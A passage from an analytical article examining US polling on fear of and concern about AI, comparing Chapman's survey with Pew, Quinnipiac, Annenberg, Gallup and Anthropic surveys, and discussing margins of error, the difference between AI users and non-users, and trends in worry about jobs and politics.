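The news coverage doesn't give the number of people in each group, so readers can only estimate the margin of error. The formula for a change between two waves also works for a gap between two groups. The table applies it to three hypothetical ways of dividing the 1,221 respondents, using the range of design effects from earlier SSRS waves. The last column shows how many of the less frequent users must have been afraid for the total to be 51.9 percent.

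| Weekly users | Never use AI | Use it less than weekly | Margin for the gap, points | Less frequent users afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 25% | 7.7 to 9.0 | 53% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 7.8 to 9.2 | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 8.6 to 10.1 | 60% |

The gap is therefore probably real, but it is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

The last column implies that if more than about a third of respondents used AI weekly, those who used it only occasionally must have been more afraid than those who never used it. Because the published figures are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from 29 to 40 percent. Weekly use that high is plausible, since 49 percent of US adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Fear would then be highest among occasional users, rather than falling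 steadily as people become more familiar with AI.

Neither カラパイア nor Madata.GR gives the same split for the other four AI items. Brancaccio told Marketplace listeners that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, and an AI-generated summary of Ayhan's translation makes the same point about AI's harms in general. Neither source gives figures for this.

It would be just as useful to break down fears unrelated to AI by how often people use AI. If weekly users are also nine points less afraid of corrupt officials or sharks, they are probably less fearful in general, and the gap in fear of AI has little to do with AI itself.

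### Three explanations

Using AI may reduce fear of it, possibly because users feel more in control. In Discover's *There's More to Technophobia Than the Fear of Technology*, Ed Day, one of the survey's founders, says that driving is dangerous but feeling in control eases drivers' fear, while a new technology can make people feel they are losing control. Someone who chooses when to consult a chatbot, and has seen it make silly mistakes, may likewise find AI less alarming.

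But a chatbot user has no control over how a political campaign uses AI. If control explains why users and non-users differ in their fear of AI, the gap should be wider for AI harming personal relationships than for AI harming politics. Chapman could check this with its existing data.

Weekly users may also be less afraid because fearful people avoid AI. Mild avoidance would be enough to produce the published figures, even if using AI never changed anyone's mind. If 35 percent of adults use AI weekly, the figures imply that about 31 percent of people who fear its effect on politics are weekly users, compared with 39 percent of people who don't fear it.

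Age, education or occupation could also affect both AI use and fear. Suppose that 40 percent of younger adults and 60 percent of older adults fear AI's effect on politics, whether or not they use AI. If 70 percent of weekly users and 25 percent of non-users are younger adults, then 46 percent of weekly users and 55 percent of non-users would have this fear. These match the published figures, even though using AI has no effect on fear in this example.

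A single survey can't separate these explanations, because each person reported their use and their fear at the same time. A researcher with the individual answers could test the third explanation by comparing users and non-users of the same age, education and occupation. But if a gap remained, the researcher still wouldn't know whether use had changed the fear or fear had changed the use. The Chapman team acknowledges this, according to カラパイア. Brancaccio also wondered whether familiarity breeds trust or "techies are by nature techno-optimists".

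Interviewing the same people more than once, in a panel study, would help. Chapman's respondents belong to a standing panel, so SSRS could interview the 2026 non-users again a year later and compare those who had started using AI with those who hadn't. But people who started might have changed in other ways, such as taking a new job.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit people who don't use AI, give a random half of them a subscription and some training, and ask everyone about their fears several months later. They would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point effect, and about 1,900 in each group for a 4.5-point effect.

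### The "technophobes" of 2015

The best-documented study of who fears AI in the Chapman data is McClure (2018), *"You're Fired," Says the Robot*, which uses Wave 2, from 2015. Paul McClure, then a sociologist at Baylor University, analyzed the answers of all 1,541 respondents. The paper appeared online in 2017 and in *Social Science Computer Review* in 2018.

McClure counted a person as a "technophobe" if they were afraid or very afraid of at least one of five things, which he listed in an interview with Mills (2017), *Should We Fear Robots?*:

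- Robots taking over people's jobs
- Robots that decide and act for themselves
- AI
- People trusting AI to do work
- Technology that the respondent doesn't understand

Chapman's 2015 list shortens the second item to "Robots", which hides the fact that respondents were rating autonomous robots in particular.

By this definition, 37 percent of respondents were technophobes. The definition is broad, since someone who feared confusing technology but not robots or AI would qualify. However, the average technophobe feared about three of the five items in Chapman's list, because the percentages for the five fears add up to 119.8, or about three times 37.

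In 2015, the share of people who feared at least one of the items was 8 points higher than the share who feared the most widely feared one. If the difference was similar in 2026, about 60 percent of adults feared at least one of the five AI harms. This is only a guess, because the items have changed.

Women, nonwhite people and people with less education were the most likely to be technophobes. McClure found this somewhat ironic, because promoters of workplace technology often promise it will reduce inequality.

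Technophobes were three times as likely as others to fear unemployment and nearly three times as likely to fear not having enough money in the future, according to a Baylor press release, *People afraid of robots much more likely to fear losing their jobs* (2017). They also had 95 percent greater odds of being unable to stop or control worrying and 76 percent greater odds of feeling that something awful might happen.

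When a group's odds are 95 percent greater, its percentage is greater by less than that. If 20 percent of other respondents couldn't control their worrying, the figure for technophobes would be about 33 percent, not 39 percent. The "three times" figures may also describe odds, in which case the percentages would differ by less than a factor of three.

The release also opens by linking technophobia to fear of losing a job to technology, but the finding it lists is about fear of unemployment in general. Someone might fear unemployment because the local economy is weak and fear robots for different reasons.

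McClure argued that technophobes "are not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". The evidence given in the release is that they feared automation more than romantic rejection, public speaking or police brutality. That shows which of their fears were strongest, but not whether they were more fearful than other people. Their higher rates of worry and dread suggest that general anxiety explains at least part of the pattern. It is also unclear whether fear of technology made people anxious or anxious people were more likely to fear technology. The direction of the link between AI use and fear in 2026 is unclear too.

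Chapman University's *FEAR Survey Bibliography* also lists a 2017 paper on these fears by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*.

*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Bot?* (Keeter, 2017), by a Chapman student, reached a similar conclusion about education. It found that older, poorer and less educated Americans were the most likely to fear technology. The data probably came from 2016, when no survey item named AI or robots. Keeter attributed the fear to a lack of experience with reliable, advanced technology. This is an early version of the idea that using AI reduces fear, and the evidence has the same weakness, because people with little experience also had lower incomes and less education.

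### Age and party in 2026

Older people may no longer be the most afraid of AI, as young adults are now at least as concerned about it as the average adult. In 2021, 31 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2026, 55 percent were, according to Pew figures in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Among all adults, the share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

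This makes age a less likely explanation for the gap in fear between users and non-users in Chapman's survey. Young adults probably use AI more than older people do, but age can explain the lower fear among users only if young people are also less afraid. If they aren't, the gap would be about as wide, or even wider, among people of the same age. However, Pew asked about general concern, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) connects young adults' unease with jobs, so they could still be less afraid than older people of AI's effects on politics.

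A separate US poll by Gallup (2026) also found growing distrust among young adults. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Trust also fell among Republicans, the most trusting political group, from 41 to 35 percent.

The same divisions may not appear in the Chapman survey, since a person can distrust companies without fearing AI's effect on elections. Chapman's researchers collect extensive background details so that they can compare fears across groups, according to Chapman University's *Survey of America Fears 2025 Key Findings* (2025). The 2025 variables in Rapoport and colleagues include age, sex, education and party, so anyone with the data file could break down responses to the workforce item by each of these.

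### Whether fear will fall as use spreads

Benzell's suggestion that fear may decline as more people use AI depends on the first explanation, that use reduces fear. Even if that explanation is entirely correct, the effect on the national figure would be small. The national fear percentage is an average of the groups, weighted by size:

national fear percentage = Σ (group's share of adults × group's fear percentage)

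If 10 percent of adults went from never using AI to using it weekly, and the share of them who were afraid fell from 55 to 46 percent as a result, the national figure would drop by 0.9 points. If every adult became a weekly user, it would drop by 5.9 points, to 46 percent. The survey can reliably detect only changes of about five points or more between waves, so it would probably miss the effect for years.

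The calculation also assumes that new users become as relaxed as existing ones. If fearful people have avoided AI so far, they may still be afraid when an employer or a new phone makes it hard to avoid. The fear percentage among weekly users would then rise as the group grew, while the national figure stayed the same. Chapman could check for this by publishing the split, with group sizes, in every wave.

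Recent data give Benzell's forecast little support, but they don't refute it. Chatbot use rose from 33 to 49 percent of US adults in two years, according to TechSpot, while the share more concerned than excited about AI barely moved in Pew's polls. Given the nine-point gap in concern between users and non-users, a 16-point rise in use would have lowered concern by only about 1.4 points, which other influences could easily have hidden. Among adults under 30, concern rose by 24 points over the five years in which chatbots became common, so other influences outweighed any reduction from use.

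### Why worried countries can have relaxed users

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports the first results of an international survey by Gallup and Microsoft, from 37 of a planned 140 countries. People who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel more positive about it. But wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more worried about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were among the most worried. The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only places where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones.

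A hypothetical pair of countries shows how both patterns can be true:

| | Adults who use AI daily | Users worried | Non-users worried | All adults worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| Country B | 20% | 30% | 40% | 38% |

In each country, users are 10 points less worried than non-users. Yet Country A has three times the share of users and is 16 points more worried overall, because something other than personal use makes everyone there more anxious. It might be the news, distrust of institutions or the kinds of jobs people have. Use and fear could also both rise within one country over time, even though users remain less afraid than non-users.

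The results for countries are mixed. Gault also reports that positive feelings increased with adoption, although the United States was an exception. People can be hopeful and worried at the same time, so a country with many users could score high on both.

Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested that people in places where stress is already high may react more negatively to AI, but said the data couldn't show how much of the reaction was to AI itself. He said "the biggest unanswered question" was whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or people who already trust it are more willing to use it.

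## What other polls show about the trend

Chapman has no earlier figures for four of its five AI items, so evidence that unease about AI is growing has to come mostly from other polls that have asked the same question more than once. In those polls, general concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose between 2024 and 2026.

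### The jump in 2023

Pew Research Center has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned, as reported by Park.

| More concerned than excited, percent | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
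| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise took place between December 2022 and early August 2023. Those two surveys are directly comparable because Pew Research Center (2026) lists the same wording for both, and both ran entirely online, with tablets for people who had no internet at home. The 2021 question began with an explanation of what AI programs do, and after June 2024 Pew added some telephone interviews. Neither difference seems to have mattered much, because the overall figure moved by only a point each time.

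OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, too late for most people to have tried it. The spread of chatbots over the following months is the obvious explanation for the jump, though Pew's figures can't separate its effect from that of the accompanying news coverage. Most of the net change came from the group that was equally concerned and excited, which fell from 46 to 36 percent. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15 to 10 percent.

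Total concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. If each age group had 500 to 900 respondents, the margin of error for a change would be about five to seven points, so both changes are probably real. Adults aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more concerned than those under 30 in 2023, but 8 points less concerned by 2026.

The known figures for Chapman's workforce item fit this timing. Fear rose by ten points between 2019 and 2024 and has changed little since. The 2023 percentage would show whether fear jumped in the same year as concern.

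### More people expect AI to cut jobs

Pew has also asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2024 survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change was 2.4 points, so the rise is much larger than chance would likely produce. The share grew from 61 to 73 percent among adults under 30, and from 58 to 63 percent among those 65 and over.

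Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a rise twice as large as Pew's in half the time. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether advances in AI are likely to decrease the number of job opportunities, increase it, or make little difference. The share expecting a decrease rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

The two pollsters ended at almost the same figure, so most of the difference is in their starting figures. The wording of the questions is a more likely reason for it than an eight-point drop in expectations of job loss between August 2024 and April 2025, followed by a surge. Pew asks about the next 20 years, while Quinnipiac gives no time frame. Someone who in 2025 expected job losses only in the distant future could have predicted them when asked by Pew but not when asked by Quinnipiac. By 2026, job losses may have seemed close enough that the time frame didn't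 matter.

Pew also offers "not sure" as an answer, which 14 percent chose in 2026. Quinnipiac's interviewers record it only if a respondent volunteers it, and 5 percent did.

### Expecting a loss and being afraid of it

Quinnipiac conducted its two polls at nearly the same times of year as Chapman's Waves 11 and 12. The share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points between the Quinnipiac polls. Over roughly the same twelve months, the share in Chapman's survey who were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce fell by at least 1.9 points.

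These results don't contradict each other, because people can expect something without fearing it, or fear something they think is unlikely. A retired accountant, for example, may be sure that AI will cut jobs but not be afraid of it. "Concerned" is a looser term that can mean fearful or only that someone thinks a subject deserves attention, so large majorities will call themselves "somewhat concerned" about almost anything serious. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 80 percent were concerned about AI, but only 38 percent were very concerned. Since 35 percent said they were excited, at least 15 percent must have been both concerned and excited.

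If everyone who feared AI replacing workers also expected it to reduce job opportunities, the share of people expecting losses who were afraid fell from 88 percent in 2025 (49.2 divided by 56) to at most 68 percent in 2026 (47.3 divided by 70). The assumption is too strict, because people can fear something they think improbable. But a fall is plausible if many of those who had newly come to expect job losses were only slightly afraid of them, since Chapman's fear percentage leaves such people out.

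That can't be the whole explanation, because Quinnipiac also recorded more worry. Among employed adults, the share very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete rose from 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent in March 2026. With about 800 employed respondents in each poll, the margin of error for that change would be a little over five points. The most likely reason Chapman found Americans in general no more afraid of AI is whatever lowered most of the fears it measured in 2026.

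The own-job figure was 24 percent in May 2023, so it fell before rising. The overall increase from 2023 was six percentage points, slightly more than chance alone would be likely to produce.

Far more people expect AI to hurt the labor market than worry about their own jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, observed that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. used the same scale to measure people's concern for society and for themselves, in an October 2025 study of 403 people for the website Clearer Thinking. Fifty-five percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4 percent were more concerned for themselves than for society.

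If the same 20-point gap applied to Chapman's workforce item, about 29 percent of adults would have feared losing their own job to AI in 2025. However, the result depends on what the question asks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 29 percent of all adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Another 30 percent weren't working, so about 41 percent of those who were working had this worry. Annenberg's figure may be higher than Quinnipiac's because it includes cut hours, which are a milder and perhaps likelier harm than an obsolete job.

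### Changes within 2026

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, which reduces the risk of a false change caused by a different mix of respondents. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years fell from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average change was even smaller.

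Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area did rise, from 49 to 61 percent, and the increase was almost the same when Annenberg compared only people interviewed twice. This supports Brancaccio's remark that Chapman's respondents had answered before local opposition hardened. Chapman's item on AI harming the environment ranked about 19th in April and might have ranked higher in July. The rise also shows that people can turn against a particular consequence of AI without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

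In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. It had not risen further by September, when it was 53 percent. Most of the 11-point increase seems to have come from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four.

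The claim that anxiety about AI reached a new high in September has weaker support. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39 percent of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos first asked the question in March. The three-point rise is within the margin of error for comparing two polls of this size, which is about four points.

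### The pace of AI and human survival

Three polls from 2026 found that most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 percent in a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, online and by phone, between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

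These three figures don't form a reliable trend because each pollster asked differently. Pew, for example, let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. The two polls with the most similar results were seven months apart. They show no sign of a rise, but they are weak evidence against one.

A view about the speed of AI development is also different from a fear of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque who worried that people would overuse AI, grow lazy and lose personal connections, but said the speed "doesn't really bother me". Someone with her views might report a fear of AI harming relationships to Chapman and still tell AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

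Three other polls in 2026 asked about the end of humanity, which Chapman's five AI items leave out. The results range from 27 to 73 percent:

- In late May and early June, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- In mid-September, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The figure comes from a Politico poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and includes 17 percent who were "almost certain" and 20 percent who saw a significant risk.
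- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38 percent of them "very" concerned as a share of all adults.

The percentage rises as the claim gets weaker, from "likely" to a moderate risk to a concern about what could happen. Recent events may also have raised the September figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for leading AI companies to slow down together, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. Chapman surveyed its respondents five months earlier, so these events could not have affected their answers.

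Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported Politico's risk estimates as terror. Public First, the London firm that polled 2,064 adults online for Politico, had asked how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified. The published margin of error, 2.2 points, also equals what the standard formula gives with no design effect. AP-NORC reported a margin of 2.9 points with slightly more respondents, so Politico's figure probably overstates the poll's precision.

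Jain's poll shows most clearly that people may call AI a grave danger without treating it as a political priority. Only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. The latter group may doubt that politicians can do anything, or they may have answered without much conviction.

### Anthropic's survey of harms

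Anthropic (2026), which builds the Claude AI models, commissioned the largest of these surveys. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry about them on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64 percent, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves at 56 percent and misinformation at 52 percent. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs ...*, rogue AI came last, at 27 percent.

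Anthropic counted any answer above the lowest point of the scale as worry. Chapman's published fear percentage is a closer match if "slightly afraid" answers are added to it. By that count, 78.8 percent feared AI replacing people in the workforce in 2025, compared with Anthropic's 64 percent. The difference is probably due to the first step of Anthropic's survey, because people who didn't mark a harm as a personal concern weren't counted as worried about it.

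The company has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, and it used the results to draw attention to its own policy proposals. It also chose the list of harms and the threshold for worry. Some results are unflattering, such as the 15 percent who trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, so there is little sign that it published only good news. YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, and the published margin of error of 0.6 points doesn't account for that.

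Among people who used AI daily at work, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who never used it. This 16-point gap is wider than the nine-point gap Chapman found for AI and politics. The same uncertainty about cause and effect applies, and Anthropic offers several explanations.

### The polls side by side

The table lists the main questions by what respondents reported. Chapman's workforce item is in the last row.

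| Poll and subject | Type of answer | Wording repeated? | Dates | Percent and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: AI in daily life | Concern against excitement | Yes, since 2022; slightly different in 2021 | Nov. 2021–June 2026 | 37 to 52; up in 2023, then flat |
| Pew Research Center: fewer jobs | Expectation | Yes | Aug. 2024–June 2026 | 64 to 71; up |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: fewer job opportunities | Expectation | Yes | Apr. 2025–Mar. 2026 | 56 to 70; up |
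| Quinnipiac University Poll: own job obsolete, employed adults | Concern | Yes | May 2023–Mar. 2026 | 24 to 21 to 30; down slightly, then up |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | Expectation | Yes | Apr. 2025–Sept. 2026 | 44 to 55 to 53; up, then flat |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact on the US | Expectation | Yes | Feb.–July 2026 | 42 to 39; no clear change |
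| Reuters: negative impact on society now | Judgment of the present | Yes | Aug.–Sept. 2026 | 36 to 39; no clear change |
| AP-NORC, from Labow: developing too fast | View of the pace | No earlier figure | Sept. 2026 | 64 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: human survival | Concern | No earlier figure | Sept. 2026 | 73 |
| Politico, from The Express Tribune: destroying humanity | Estimate of risk | No earlier figure | Sept. 2026 | 63 |
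| Anthropic: job loss | Worry | First survey | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 64 |
| Chapman: AI replacing people in the workforce | Fear | Yes, since at least 2024 | Mar. 2024–Apr. 2026 | 46.8 to 49.2 to 47.3 or lower; no clear change |

Chapman's results are closest to those from Pew's question on concern, which also show no clear change between 2024 and 2026. The two surveys measure different things, and the near match between Pew's 52 percent and Chapman's 51.9 percent for AI harming the political process is a coincidence. Pew's respondents weigh concern against excitement, so someone who is mildly concerned and not at all excited counts fully toward the 52 percent.

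Quinnipiac's polls conflict most clearly with Chapman's. Their results on three repeated questions rose by nine points or more in the year when Chapman's workforce item fell. Quinnipiac interviews people by phone and Chapman surveys them online, but neither changed its method between the two years, so that difference can't easily explain the opposite changes.

### Jobs, the economy and politics

Chapman's respondents feared AI harming the economy more than AI replacing people at work, but in other polls more people see harm to jobs than to the economy. In Annenberg's surveys, 58 percent expected a negative effect on employment and 38 percent expected one on the economy, though Annenberg asked the two questions a few months apart. In an April Fox News poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI hurts job creation and 42 percent said that it hurts the national economy (Balara, 2026, *Voters see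 AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

The difference between expectation and fear explains most of the discrepancy here. Annenberg and Fox News let people say that AI will help the economy, and 19 and 27 percent did, respectively. Chapman's item doesn't offer that choice. People can reasonably expect higher output and fewer jobs at once, and someone who expects growth can still fear a crash. The environment results show a similar reversal. More people in Annenberg's surveys expected harm to the environment (48 percent) than to the economy, while Chapman's environment item ranked about twelve places below its economy item.

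The other evidence is closer to Chapman's on politics. About half of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to make online news and information less accurate. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38 percent wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads, and another 45 percent wanted it to require disclosure. Travis M. found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people more than job losses did. That order resembles Chapman's, but the participants were recruited from an online platform and had read a description of each harm. The description of misinformation mentioned Russian propaganda.

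However, none of the repeated questions in the table is about politics, so they provide no trend for the AI fear that ranked highest in Chapman's survey.
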